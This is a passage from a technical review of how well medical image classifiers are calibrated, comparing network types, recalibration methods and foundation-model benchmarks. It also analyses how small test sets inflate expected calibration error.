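It is much less clear that convolution is the reason. Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks pick up patterns at several scales, that the edge and texture detectors they learn from ImageNet transfer well, and that their focus on small neighbourhoods suits standardised medical images. They suspect that the transformer approach of cutting an image into patches and treating each as a token may transfer less well. Their experiments do not separate the effects of these properties. They tested two networks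 of each type, and the types also differed in pretraining and in how well the chosen learning rates suited them. The convolutional networks also made fewer mistakes, which usually lowers the ECE of an overconfident network.

Two other medical studies include the comparison, with mixed results. In *An early evaluation of MedSigLIP in thyroid cytology*, researchers classified images of thyroid cells using pretrained networks with fixed weights. Among the networks pretrained on ImageNet, the transformer was the worst calibrated, as Hekler and colleagues would predict. But MedSigLIP, a transformer pretrained on medical images, was the best calibrated of all. *Sparse-Observation Multi-Horizon Glaucoma Progression Forecasting with Biologically Constrained Temporal Consistency* compares networks that predict how glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, will progress.

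| Network | Type | ECE, thyroid cells | ECE, glaucoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 4.4% | – |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | – | 5.0% |
| EfficientNet | Convolutional | 5.2% | 30.4% |
| MobileNet | Convolutional | – | 15.3% |
| Vision Transformer | Transformer | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| MedSigLIP | Transformer, medical pretraining | 2.5% | – |

ResNet and ConvNeXt again beat the Vision Transformer, which gives some independent support to Hekler and colleagues' ranking of particular networks. The results don't support explaining that ranking by network type, since EfficientNet, which is convolutional like MobileNet, was better calibrated than the Vision Transformer on thyroid cells but four times worse on glaucoma. The thyroid results suggest that pretraining on medical images is a more useful property than network type, although they come from a single task.

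### Which recalibration method did best

The ranking of recalibration methods also reversed. Splines and isotonic regression had performed best on ImageNet, but temperature scaling and ensemble temperature scaling were the most reliable on the medical datasets. Hekler and colleagues conclude that sophisticated methods developed on natural images may not generalise to medicine.

The size of the calibration set is an obvious alternative explanation. Guo and colleagues had already found that isotonic regression did worse than temperature scaling on photograph datasets with few images per class. The ultrasound collection has only 780 images, so its validation set is very small. *Independent evaluation of machine learning and deep learning models for breast cancer* also reports a higher ECE on this collection than on two tissue collections for all five of its networks, and attributes this partly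 to the collection's small size.

Dataset size explains the result on retinal scans less easily, because a twentieth of that collection's 109,309 images would roughly match the 5,000 that Hekler and colleagues used for recalibration on ImageNet. Another possible explanation is that class proportions differ between the validation and test images, since a flexible method fits the validation proportions more closely. The number of classes may also matter. The team's version of isotonic regression fits one curve to the probabilities of all classes together, so each ImageNet image contributes a thousand probabilities, while each ultrasound image contributes two. The study does not vary any of these factors separately.

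The smaller gains on three of the four collections are also ambiguous, because recalibration might have failed to correct a real error or there might have been little error to correct, as with the cross-entropy network on NLST. Only a failure to correct a real error would count against transfer. On the skin images, the gains matched those on natural images, so the methods clearly transferred.

For both natural and medical images, Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt followed by a simple method such as temperature scaling. The ImageNet figures alone would have supported choosing ConvNeXt over the Vision Transformer, as long as the reader compared the networks after recalibration.

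### Corrupted skin images

Hekler and colleagues also altered the HAM10000 images in 15 ways at five levels of severity. Some changes were general, such as noise and blur, and others imitated flaws in clinical images, such as black corners or writing on the image. Calibration error rose with classification error for all four networks. BEiT's accuracy and calibration deteriorated least, but ConvNeXt had the lowest ECE and the highest accuracy under corruption.

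On ImageNet, the same two designs had shown the opposite pattern, with calibration improving as image quality fell. Retraining on skin images removed that benefit. Hekler and colleagues infer that it came from how developers had trained the networks, particularly from pretraining on vast numbers of similar images, rather than from their design.

This is the best supported of their explanations, because the networks behaved differently even though their design stayed the same. But both the training and the images changed between the two tests. The newer ImageNet networks had extensive pretraining and regularisation and were underconfident at the start. The skin networks began with pretrained weights and were then briefly retrained on a few thousand images, with settings chosen for accuracy. Any network that is no longer underconfident loses the protection that underconfidence gave it, whatever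 the images show.

Retraining the same four networks, in the same way, on a small collection of photographs, such as the bird species or car models that Guo and colleagues used, would help separate the effect of medical images from the effect of retraining on little data. If ResNet and ConvNeXt did best there too, and calibration again worsened with corruption, the cause would be retraining on little data. If the ImageNet pattern held, the medical images themselves would be the more likely cause. Hekler and colleagues used no small photograph collection. The only smaller set of photographs that Gao and colleagues used was the long-tailed CIFAR-10, on which they trained a different network for a ten-class task.

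## The view that the dataset and the training setup matter more than the field

Gao and colleagues and Hekler and colleagues both changed much more than the kind of image when they moved from photographs to medical images, and a third view attributes their results to those other changes. It holds that "medical" is too broad a category to predict how a calibration method will behave. Results on retinal photographs may not hold on chest X-rays, results on one collection of tissue slides may not hold on another, and changing one training setting can change how methods rank on the same dataset. If this is right, a method's record on lung CT is hardly a better guide to skin images than its record on CIFAR-10.

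None of the four studies that supply most of the evidence measured calibration on everyday photographs. They can therefore show that results vary widely within medicine, but not that results vary more within medicine than between medicine and photographs. Roschewitz and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, and most of the secondary effects they found did not follow the divide between medical images and photographs.

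### Three tasks in one study

An early sign came from *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging* (Mustafa, Loh and colleagues, 2021), in which a Google team tested whether pretraining on very large photograph collections helps medical classifiers. They took ResNets with 24 million to 380 million parameters, pretrained on 1.3 million, 14 million or 300 million photographs, and trained them further on three medical tasks.

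| | Chest X-ray | Mammography | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | CheXpert | Screening in the United Kingdom | Photographs from handheld devices |
| Prediction | Five findings, each yes or no | Cancer within 39 months | 26 conditions or "other" |
| Source of the labels | Software reading the reports | Biopsy | Averaged opinions of dermatologists |
| Special measures in training | – | Focal loss (γ = 1.5), extra sampling of cancers | Soft labels |

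On chest X-rays and mammograms, network size and the amount of pretraining had little effect on ECE. On skin images, all the networks were well calibrated, and pretraining on the two larger collections always gave a lower ECE than pretraining on ImageNet. ECE differed much more between the three tasks than between networks. Mustafa and colleagues suspected that choices such as the focal loss in mammography and the averaged labels in dermatology affected calibration more than the choice of network.

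Oversampling of cancers may also have contributed to the miscalibration. In training, the team showed the network cancers about as often as healthy cases, but only 1,003 of the 49,936 test cases (2%) had cancer. If nothing corrected for this, the predicted odds of cancer were about 49 times too high, enough to turn a true risk of 0.5% into 20% and one of 2% into 50%. Focal loss would then pull the extreme probabilities towards 50%. Neither distortion depends on what the images show, so both would also affect a rare class of photographs.

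Models were best calibrated on the skin images, which Mustafa and colleagues describe as visually similar to natural images. This could support the view that the field matters, but each task had its own labels, loss and network design, so the study cannot show whether the field made the difference. Mustafa and colleagues also give ECE only in charts and report no recalibration.

### Pretraining on three medical datasets

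Sambyal and colleagues kept more of the setup constant. They trained three sizes of ResNet on retinal photographs, lymph-node tissue and chest X-rays, in three ways. One version began from random weights and another from ImageNet weights. The last began from ImageNet weights and had an extra task, which was to predict whether the team had rotated the image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Its loss was

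L = L(diagnosis) + λ · L(rotation)

Self-supervision means learning from labels that the researchers can generate themselves, such as the angle of rotation. The team chose λ between 0.1 and 1 for each dataset and network based on accuracy on validation images.

ImageNet pretraining improved accuracy, but its effect on calibration depended on the dataset and the measure. On the retinal images, it generally improved the Brier score, though perhaps only by separating the classes better, and its effect on ECE was mixed. On the chest X-rays, pretraining clearly raised accuracy but hardly changed calibration. For the larger networks, ECE was better with ordinary pretraining than with the rotation task, while adaptive calibration error was better with the rotation task. The X-ray dataset has 317 images, with a fifth of them in the test set, so one extra mistake lowers accuracy by about 1.6 percentage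 points.

The rotation task helped more, but not equally on every dataset. It lowered calibration error on the retinal images for every network and every training size from 500 to 10,000 images, with the largest gain for the largest network. It helped less on tissue and had no consistent effect on the chest X-rays. Sambyal and colleagues point out that the tissue task was easier. The rotation task may also suit tissue badly, because a patch of lymph node has no natural top, so there is less to learn from guessing its angle.

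The starting weights mattered as well. With weights pretrained on RadImageNet, which contains only medical images, the rotation task's advantage on retinal images mostly shrank to a marginal one. The effect of self-supervision on calibration therefore differed across the three medical datasets, and on the retinal images it also depended on the pretraining.

### Eight foundation models on six tissue datasets

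The most detailed evidence comes from a single specialty, pathology. *PRISM* (Koyun, 2026) compared eight foundation models on six collections of small tissue images (tiles). CLIP was trained on general web images and their captions, and PLIP and CONCH on pathology images with text. The other five (UNI, Virchow2, GigaPath, H-Optimus-0 and Midnight) were each trained on between 92,000 and 3.1 million slides without text.

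Koyun used these models without retraining them. Each model turned every tile into an embedding, a fixed list of numbers, and Koyun trained a simple classifier called a linear probe to predict the diagnosis from it. The probes trained on 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the labels, with three random seeds each. Eight models, six datasets, six label budgets and three seeds give 864 runs, or 288 combinations after averaging over seeds. The table shows the range of temperatures and ECE across the eight models when the probes trained on all the labels.

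| Dataset | Classes | Training tiles at 1% | Training tiles at 100% | Tiles for fitting T | Fitted T | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCamelyon (lymph node) | 2 | 2,620 | 262,144 | 32,768 | 1.04 to 1.40 | 3.0% to 5.6% |
| MHIST (colorectal polyps) | 2 | 18 | 1,849 | 326 | 0.61 to 0.88 | 5.4% to 10.7% |
| CRC (colorectal tissue) | 9 | 696 | 70,000 | 15,000 | 0.56 to 0.78 | 0.1% to 0.4% |
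| BRACS (breast) | 7 | 33 | 3,657 | 312 | 0.74 to 0.98 | 1.8% to 8.1% |
| SPIDER-Breast | 18 | 682 | 68,730 | 12,128 | 0.60 to 0.71 | 2.5% to 3.7% |
| LungHist700 | 7 | 7 | 483 | 103 | 0.36 to 0.51 | 7.8% to 17.6% |

The dataset determined whether a probe was overconfident or underconfident. With all labels, every model was overconfident on PatchCamelyon and underconfident on the other five datasets. UNI, for example, needed a temperature of 1.33 on PatchCamelyon and 0.68 on MHIST, although both are two-class tissue tasks. The size of the foundation model had almost no relation to the temperature. The probe was underconfident in 252 of the 288 combinations (189 of the 192 with more than two classes and 63 of the 96 with two).

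This is the opposite of the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues found on photographs, but the probe explains it better than the tissue does. To keep its weights small, the probe minimises

½ ‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ lossᵢ

where w stands for the weights, the sum runs over the training tiles, and C sets how much the training errors count against the penalty on large weights. Koyun fixed C at 1 throughout. The sum grows with the number of tiles and the penalty does not, so the penalty dominates when there are few tiles. Embeddings in this study also have a length of 1, which limits the scores further.

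The effect can be large when the training set is small. If the set has seven tiles, one from each of seven classes, and their embeddings are at right angles to one another, the tiles are very easy to separate. Yet solving the expression above for C = 1 gives each training tile a probability of only 28% for its own class. A probe trained on so little data must be underconfident on new tiles if it classifies them reasonably well. With PatchCamelyon's 262,144 tiles, the penalty hardly matters and the underconfidence disappears.

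### One setting changed the calibration ranking

Koyun then varied C over five values from 0.01 to 100 on MHIST, BRACS and LungHist700, and compared the rankings of the eight models with those at C = 1. Kendall's correlation, τ, measures how well two rankings agree:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Eight models form 28 pairs. For AUROC, the average τ was 0.82, so about 91% of the pairs kept their order. For ECE before recalibration, the average τ was 0.02, so 51% kept their order, about what a random ordering would give.

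Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network also changed the ECE rankings more than the AUROC rankings. The two probes' AUROC rankings had a correlation of 0.85, while their ECE rankings had a correlation of only 0.29. On BRACS with 10% of the labels, the correlation between ECE rankings was negative, at −0.64. The neural network was also better calibrated, by an average of 12.8 percentage points with 1% of the labels. On LungHist700, as the labels increased from 1% to 100%, UNI's ECE rose from 21.3% to 31.3% with the linear probe but fell from 14.4% to 8.6% with the neural network.

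A claim that one of these foundation models is better calibrated than another would therefore mostly reflect the choice of probe. The same doubt applies to comparisons between photographs and medical images, where researchers seldom hold such settings fixed. But Koyun reports the sweep over C only for ECE before recalibration. The rankings may be steadier after temperature scaling, because C mainly changes the size of the scores, which temperature scaling corrects. The rankings were also steadier when the probe was tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on, with a τ of 0.59 for ECE.

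CLIP's results show why a low ECE may mean little here. With 1% of the labels, CLIP had the lowest AUROC of the eight models on PatchCamelyon, BRACS and LungHist700, and the lowest ECE after scaling. On BRACS it put 92% of the test tiles in one class. Models with a higher AUROC tended to be slightly worse calibrated with 1% of the labels (a rank correlation of −0.24) and better calibrated with all of them (0.52). This pattern depended on C, since the equivalent contrast for unscaled ECE shrank at C = 10 and reversed at C = 0.1 and below.

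The rankings of eight models by ECE after temperature scaling also did not agree between PatchCamelyon and Camelyon17, two versions of the same lymph-node task. The models' AUROC rankings agreed fairly well, with a τ between 0.50 and 0.79 depending on the label budget, and CLIP and PLIP came last on both datasets. Image preparation may be part of the reason, because on PatchCamelyon three of the models, CLIP, PLIP and Midnight, received images with colours standardised differently from the way their developers specify. The datasets also differ in source and tile size. These differences are still far smaller than the difference between lymph-node images and natural photographs.

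### Where temperature scaling failed

Temperature scaling did not lower ECE in 49 of the 288 combinations. On SPIDER-Breast with 1% of the labels, it reduced H-Optimus-0's ECE from 46.5% to 2.0%, but it slightly increased UNI's ECE on MHIST with 5% or 10% of the labels.

The failures were concentrated on MHIST, PatchCamelyon and LungHist700. MHIST and PatchCamelyon are the two-class datasets, for which Koyun measured positive-class calibration, and a temperature cannot correct probabilities that are consistently too high for one class. LungHist700 had only 103 tiles for fitting T, and with 1% of the labels the fitted value hit the lower limit of 0.1 for four models. The fitted value also hit the lower limit, 0.25, in Albzour and Lam's cervical-cell study. On MHIST with 1% of the labels, every probe assigned more than 99% of the test images to one class. These explanations would all apply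 equally to a small or imbalanced set of photographs.

With at least 5% of the labels, temperature scaling brought ECE below 10% for every model on PatchCamelyon, CRC and SPIDER-Breast, and in all but one case on BRACS. On MHIST and LungHist700, ECE stayed above 10% in 62 of 80 cases. Temperature scaling would therefore have looked almost perfect in a study that used only CRC, but doubtful for medical images in one that used only LungHist700.

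The results for small label budgets look better than a hospital could expect, because Koyun always fitted the temperature T on the full validation set. When training used 1% of the labels, the validation set supplied 90% to 96% of the labels used. Shrinking the validation set in proportion to the training labels raised ECE after scaling by only 0.9 points on average, but it left just three validation images for MHIST.

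### Five hospitals with one label definition

In PRISM, Koyun also trained probes on one dataset and applied them to another, in both directions between PatchCamelyon and MHIST and between CRC and BRACS. The positive class has a different meaning in each dataset of a pair. For example, a probe trained to find tumour in lymph nodes has to find precancerous polyps, and its AUROC is near 0.5. For comparison, Koyun used Camelyon17, where five hospitals share one definition of tumour but differ in scanner, staining and patients. Training at each hospital and testing at each of the others gives 20 pairs.

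Each hospital contributed 20,000 patches, half of them tumour. Koyun split them into training, validation and test sets by patch, because splitting by slide produced sets that ranged from 0.1% to 83% tumour, and ECE would then have measured the tumour share. Patches from one slide can therefore appear in both training and test sets, which makes results within a hospital look better than they should but cannot affect results between hospitals.

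More training labels had opposite effects in the two experiments. In transfer between datasets with different labels, going from 1% to 100% of the source labels raised ECE on the new dataset in 28 of 32 combinations of model and dataset pair. In transfer between hospitals, the same increase raised ECE in 10 of 160 cases, and ECE fell by 14.9 points on average. The two outcomes differed in how well the probe discriminated on the new data.

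| AUROC on the new data | Combinations | ECE rose with more labels | Average change in ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.55 | 16 | 14 | +8.1 |
| 0.55 to 0.70 | 17 | 15 | +8.9 |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 7 | 6 | +11.0 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 13 | 1 | −7.4 |
| Above 0.95 | 139 | 2 | −17.2 |

The probe's formula suggests a likely mechanism. As labels accumulate, the penalty on large weights matters less and the probe becomes more confident. If its average confidence rises from 70% to 90%, the gap between confidence and accuracy narrows from 25 points to 5 at a hospital where it is right 95% of the time, but widens from 20 points to 40 on a task where it is right half the time. Koyun found support for this by loosening the penalty directly. When probes trained on all of MHIST were tested on PatchCamelyon, four of the slide models (UNI, Virchow2, GigaPath and H-Optimus-0) had an ECE of 22% to 25% at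 C = 0.01 and 44% to 50% at C = 100, where the penalty is weaker. GigaPath's AUROC on that transfer, with all labels and C = 1, was 0.487, which is no better than guessing.

The 0.85 threshold is uncertain because only seven combinations fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In the hospital experiment, the only combinations below 0.85 are eight of CLIP's 20. By the published counts, ECE rose in seven of those eight and in one of the other 12, so the evidence for a threshold among hospitals comes from a single model. The wider relationship is better supported. The rank correlation between AUROC on the new hospital and the trend in ECE is −0.65, and it is −0.78 when both experiments are pooled. Koyun presents this as an association in these settings, not as a general rule.

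A temperature fitted on the source data showed the same split. It made ECE worse on the new data in 61% of cases when the labels had changed meaning, but in only 16% of cases between hospitals. With all labels, the probe's average ECE varied about twice as much across test hospitals (standard deviation 4.3 points) as across training hospitals (2.0 points). The test and training hospitals mattered equally for AUROC.

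PRISM's main results all come from small image tiles, fixed embeddings and a linear probe. Koyun tested fine-tuning, which also updates the foundation model's weights, in only 36 runs, too few to draw a conclusion. Hospitals that fine-tune whole networks may see less underconfidence because they are not using a heavily penalised linear layer.

### Vision-language models on retina, tissue and chest X-ray

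A second benchmark from 2026, *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues), covers several specialties and tests eight vision-language models, which learn from pairs of images and text. Such a model classifies an image by comparing it with a short phrase for each class, called a prompt, and turning the similarities into probabilities. The team used prompt tuning, which fits the prompt on a few labelled images (here 16 per class) and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

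Four of the eight models were versions of CLIP. The others were PLIP and QuiltNet, trained on tissue images; MedCLIP, trained on radiology images and reports; and BioMedCLIP, trained on a much broader biomedical collection. All eight classified retinal photographs by severity of diabetic eye disease. PLIP and QuiltNet also classified tissue, and MedCLIP and BioMedCLIP also classified chest X-rays. This makes 12 settings, each pairing one model with one task.

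Sharifdeen and colleagues compared seven options on each, including a baseline of prompt tuning with no calibration method. Two others were standard label smoothing and temperature scaling. Margin-based label smoothing limits how far the top score can exceed the others, and MDCA penalises gaps between confidence and accuracy in each class. The remaining two keep the scores close to the range they had before tuning. The next table shows the ECE of the four medical models, averaged over the datasets in each specialty.

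| Model | Tested on | Baseline | Label smoothing | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLIP | Retina | 3.4% | 9.4% | 5.5% |
| PLIP | Tissue | 7.0% | 5.7% | 6.4% |
| QuiltNet | Retina | 3.5% | 4.7% | 6.5% |
| QuiltNet | Tissue | 6.2% | 4.2% | 6.1% |
| MedCLIP | Retina | 6.7% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| MedCLIP | Chest X-ray | 24.0% | 24.2% | 23.9% |
| BioMedCLIP | Retina | 3.9% | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| BioMedCLIP | Chest X-ray | 7.8% | 8.2% | 7.8% |

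Label smoothing raised ECE for all eight models on retinal images, but on tissue it gave the lowest ECE of the seven options for both models, PLIP and QuiltNet. The effect therefore differed between specialties even for the same pretrained model. Sharifdeen and colleagues found that underconfidence was common on the retinal images, while overconfidence was more prominent for PLIP and QuiltNet on tissue. Label smoothing lowers confidence, so it should help overconfident models and harm underconfident ones.

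Label smoothing can improve calibration on one tissue dataset and worsen it on another. On PaNuke, a collection of cell images, it cut PLIP's ECE from 12.0% to 3.0%. On the colorectal images that Koyun calls CRC, it raised PLIP's ECE from 4.1% to 7.9% and QuiltNet's from 1.5% to 2.3%. All eight of Koyun's linear probes were underconfident on those images, and label smoothing lowers confidence, so the two benchmarks are consistent despite using different classifiers.

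The comparison of models is harder to interpret. Sharifdeen and colleagues conclude that medical pretraining generally gives better calibration than CLIP's general pretraining but does not guarantee it. Yet the two models with the lowest baseline ECE on retinal photographs were PLIP and QuiltNet, which were pretrained on tissue images, so similarity between the pretraining images and the task cannot explain their result. MedCLIP had the highest ECE of the eight models on retinal photographs and a very high ECE on chest X-rays.

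MedCLIP's poor calibration on chest X-rays looks like a problem of logit scale. On a COVID-19 collection, its accuracy was 79.5% and its ECE was 29.3%. All its predictions fell into one confidence bin, so its average confidence must have been 50.1%, barely above the 50% minimum for two classes. The model ranked the classes reasonably well but gave them almost equal probabilities. A temperature of about 0.003 would have corrected most of the miscalibration, but the ECE was still 29.3% after temperature scaling, so the procedure evidently never reached that value.

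That casts doubt on the benchmark's most surprising result, that temperature scaling raised ECE for all eight models on retinal images. The published tables add to the doubt because they give two different versions of CLIP identical figures after temperature scaling on all four retinal datasets. For one of the two, accuracy on one dataset also changes by almost two points, which temperature scaling cannot cause. The result is a weak reason to abandon a method that worked in most of the other studies.

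### Rankings at home and on outside data

Sharifdeen and colleagues tested the third view most directly by asking whether the best calibration method on one dataset is also the best on another from the same specialty. For each model, they ranked the seven options by ECE on a home dataset and again on outside datasets, such as retinal photographs from other collections, then computed Kendall's correlation between the two rankings.

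Across 30 such tests, the average correlation was −0.06. The correlation was negative in 17 tests and positive in 13, and none of the positive correlations was significant. This lack of significance means little, because a single test would usually miss moderate real agreement. Seven options form only 21 pairs, and at least 18 of them must be in the same order for the correlation to reach about 0.7, the level needed for significance at the usual 5% threshold.

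The average is more informative. If the rankings were unrelated and the 30 tests independent, the average would usually fall within about 0.11 of zero, as −0.06 does. A true correlation of 0.4 would have stood out clearly. The real range is wider because the tests share models and home datasets. The finding is mainly about retinal photographs, since 24 of the 30 tests used retinal images, four used tissue and two used chest X-rays.

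Another count from the benchmark supports the same conclusion. Sharifdeen and colleagues report that the baseline was most often the best option on home data. The averages in their tables show at most a thin lead, with the baseline and MDCA each having the lowest ECE in three of the 12 settings. On outside data, the baseline never had the lowest ECE. One of the two options that restrict the range of the scores had it most often, in five of the 12 settings, but that option was usually among the worst on home data.

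Some rankings held up better with adaptive calibration error than with ECE, particularly for two of the CLIP models on retinal images. However, the tables list the same adaptive errors for PLIP on retinal photographs as on tissue, which cannot be right, so that comparison is hard to rely on.

Other choices in the same pipeline had larger effects than the calibration method. On the retinal datasets, Sharifdeen and colleagues compared six ways of tuning the prompt without any calibration method. Three gave an ECE between about 3.5% and 4.8%, while another gave about 23% with only slightly lower accuracy. The wording of the initial prompt also mattered. Among seven wordings, "a photo of a", the standard phrase for natural images, was the most stable, and a phrase about the level of retinal disease was the least stable.

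Results also varied with the random seed. On retinal images, the standard deviation of ECE across three seeds ranged from 0.25 points for BioMedCLIP to 2.49 for MedCLIP. The baseline, MDCA and margin-based label smoothing had average ECEs within one point of each other on the retinal datasets for every model. Much of their ranking could therefore be due to chance, even on the home data, which would pull the correlations towards zero whether or not the datasets differed.

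## How much of the disagreement comes from small samples and from the measure

On a finite test set, ECE is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model, and it rises as the test set shrinks. Medical test sets are often small, so when a study finds that recalibration helps less on ultrasound scans than on photographs, some of the difference may come from the number of test images.

### The ECE that chance alone produces

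Take a bin of n predictions whose confidence is exactly right, so that each is correct with probability p. The share of correct predictions still varies from one test set to the next, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p) / n). ECE counts every gap between confidence and accuracy as positive, so these chance gaps add up across bins instead of cancelling. The average size of a normally distributed error is about 0.8 standard deviations, which gives

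expected gap ≈ 0.8 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If N test images fill M bins equally, each bin holds N/M images, and

chance ECE ≈ 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)) × √(M / N)

With 15 bins, a model that is right 85% of the time has a chance ECE of about 9% on 156 test images and about 1% on 10,000. Halving it takes four times as many images. The formula assumes the same accuracy in every bin, but spreading the confidences evenly from 70% to 100% would lower the chance ECE on 156 images only to about 8%. *V-ECE* (2026) gives the same explanation for the effect. ECE measures the distance between a model's confidences and a histogram fitted on the same data, and noise in the histogram inflates that distance.

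The figure of 156 is the size of a real test set. *MedMNIST v2* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2021) provides fixed training, validation and test splits for 18 biomedical datasets. Hekler and colleagues used the splits for four of these datasets in their medical experiments, with 15 bins of equal size. The table gives the chance ECE at two levels of accuracy for each test set and for the 45,000 ImageNet images they tested on.

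| Collection | Training / validation / test images | Chance ECE at 85% accuracy | Chance ECE at 95% accuracy | Effect of recalibration, compared with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 546 / 78 / 156 | 8.9% | 5.4% | Smaller |
| Children's chest X-rays | 4,708 / 524 / 624 | 4.4% | 2.7% | Smaller |
| Retinal scans | 97,477 / 10,832 / 1,000 | 3.5% | 2.1% | Smaller |
| Skin lesions | 7,007 / 1,003 / 2,005 | 2.5% | 1.5% | About the same |
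| ImageNet | – / 5,000 / 45,000 | 0.5% | 0.3% | – |

The three collections on which recalibration helped less are the three with the smallest test sets. Even a perfect correction can appear to fail on a small test set. Suppose a network is right 85% of the time and overconfident by 5 points at every confidence level, and recalibration removes the overconfidence completely. Its measured ECE would fall from 5.0% to 0.5% on the ImageNet test images, from 5.1% to 2.5% on the skin images, and only from 9.7% to 8.9% on the ultrasound images.

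Small test sets could therefore have produced the whole pattern, although four collections are too few to prove it. Hekler and colleagues show their medical ECEs only in charts, so there are no published numbers from which to subtract the chance level.

### Fitting a recalibration method on 78 images

Small validation sets also make the fitted correction unreliable. The ultrasound validation set has 78 images, and a network that is right 85% of the time makes about 12 mistakes on them. If isotonic regression divides the 78 images into five steps of about 16, each step's estimated accuracy has a standard error of 9 percentage points. A step whose true accuracy is 95% has a 44% chance of containing no mistakes, in which case isotonic regression assigns 100% confidence to every later prediction on that step.

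Temperature scaling uses all 78 images to fit one number. For a network whose confidences are all near 85%, chance moves the corrected confidence by about 4 points in either direction. That error is still large, but it is less than half that of isotonic regression, so it would be surprising if isotonic regression had beaten temperature scaling on this collection, whatever the images depicted.

The flexible methods did worse on the retinal scans, but a shortage of calibration images cannot explain this, because the validation set has 10,832 images. Yang and colleagues took those images from the original dataset's training set and the test images from its separate validation set, so the calibration and test images may differ in difficulty or class proportions. The 1,000 test images may also be too few to distinguish methods whose true ECEs differ by a point.

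### Cases in which temperature scaling raised ECE

Two 2026 medical studies report that temperature scaling sometimes made ECE worse. Güneş (2026), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Imaging via Mamba State Space Models*, applied it to two convolutional networks on skin lesions and chest X-rays. Aboshosha, Ul Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *AI-driven diagnosis of mpox using deep learning models*, applied it to seven networks that distinguish mpox from other skin conditions, and published ECEs for three of them and for a weighted average of all seven. Both studies used 15 equal-width bins. The mpox figures are averages over five test folds, each with its own temperature.

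| Task | Network | Fitted T | Test images | ECE before | ECE after | Chance ECE, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, 3 classes | ResNet-18 | 1.37 | 300 or 588 | 11.9% | 5.9% | 4% to 6% |
| Skin lesions, 3 classes | EfficientNet-B0 | 0.84 | 300 or 588 | 4.3% | 6.4% | 4% to 6% |
| Chest X-ray, 5 findings | ResNet-18 | 0.96 | 202 | 14.5% | 12.9% | – |
| Chest X-ray, 5 findings | EfficientNet-B0 | 0.90 | 202 | 13.8% | 11.6% | – |
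| Mpox or not | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Varies | 158 to 195 per fold | 7.7% | 8.5% | 6% |
| Mpox or not | Vision Transformer | Varies | 158 to 195 per fold | 9.4% | 8.1% | 6% |
| Mpox or not | MobileNetV3 | Varies | 158 to 195 per fold | 10.3% | 10.7% | 6% |
| Mpox or not | Average of seven | Varies | 158 to 195 per fold | 11.4% | 10.4% | 6% |

The last column accounts for equal-width bins that must stay empty. With three classes, confidence cannot fall below 33%, so only 10 of the 15 bins can contain predictions, and with two classes only eight can. The figures are upper estimates because chance ECE is lower when predictions are concentrated in a few bins.

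For the skin task, Güneş drew 1,000 images each of nevus, melanoma and benign keratosis from HAM10000. The paper gives the size of the test set as about 300 images in one place and 588 in another. Either way, chance makes the ECE of a calibrated network vary by only 1 to 1.5 points between test sets, so the six-point improvement in ResNet-18 is too large to be chance. EfficientNet-B0's ECE before scaling was already about what chance alone would give a calibrated network, so temperature scaling had no measurable miscalibration to correct. A temperature of 0.84 raises a confidence of 68% to about 71%. The network's accuracy on the test set is uncertain by 2 to 3 points, so the increase in ECE from 4.3% to 6.4% is weak evidence that scaling did any harm.

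If it did, the validation images are the likely reason. Güneş's own network was 75.0% accurate on the validation set but 68.9% accurate on the test set. Researchers usually keep the version of a network that does best on the validation images, which makes it look more accurate than it is. A temperature fitted on the same images then comes out too low and leaves the network overconfident on new ones. Güneş does not give the validation accuracy of EfficientNet-B0, so this explanation is a guess.

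Both papers attribute the increases in ECE to a temperature below 1 amplifying underconfidence, but a temperature below 1 raises confidence and so reduces underconfidence. If ECE rises, either the temperature raised confidence too far or the network was not underconfident on the test images.

The chest X-ray figures should carry little weight, even though ECE fell for both networks. Güneş had only the 202 images of the official CheXpert validation set and apparently used them both to fit T and to measure the result. Güneş also used an unusual measure of confidence, the average of the five predicted probabilities. A network that correctly rules out all five findings in a healthy patient, giving each a 5% probability, would therefore have a "confidence" of only 5%.

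The drop for ResNet-18 also shows how sensitive ECE is to bin edges. A temperature of 0.96 changes every probability by less than one percentage point, so ECE would have fallen by less than one point if every image had stayed in its bin. It fell by 1.6 points, so the rest of the drop must come from images that moved to another bin.

In the mpox study, temperature scaling lowered ECE in 14 of 20 combinations of model and fold, raised it in five and left one unchanged. MobileNetV3's average ECE rose only because of one fold, where it went from 10.5% to 14.9%, and fell slightly in the other four. ConvNeXt-Tiny and the seven-network average also had their largest increases in that fold, so its validation set may be unrepresentative. Each validation set had roughly 140 images, which leaves about 3 points of chance error in a typical confidence. The average changes of 0.4 and 0.8 points in the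 table are well within that error.

A larger test set makes it easier to tell real differences in ECE from chance. *Confidence–Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente, 2026) tested a network on 8,483 chest X-rays in three classes. The network was 97% accurate and had an ECE of 0.56%, which ordinary temperature scaling lowered to 0.39%. With 15 bins, chance alone could produce an ECE of up to 0.6%, so the test could not detect any miscalibration before or after scaling. The paper's own method, which uses two temperatures chosen by a different criterion, raised ECE to 1.00%. That increase is beyond chance, but the criterion was designed to match confidence with the spread of the predicted probabilities, not to minimise ECE.

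Chance cannot explain every poor result. Güneş's network was also tested on 7,180 colorectal tissue images, where chance alone would give an ECE of about 1.5%. Temperature scaling lowered its ECE only from 13.2% to 11.9%. These test images come from a different clinical centre than the validation images.

### How fitting on likelihood can raise ECE

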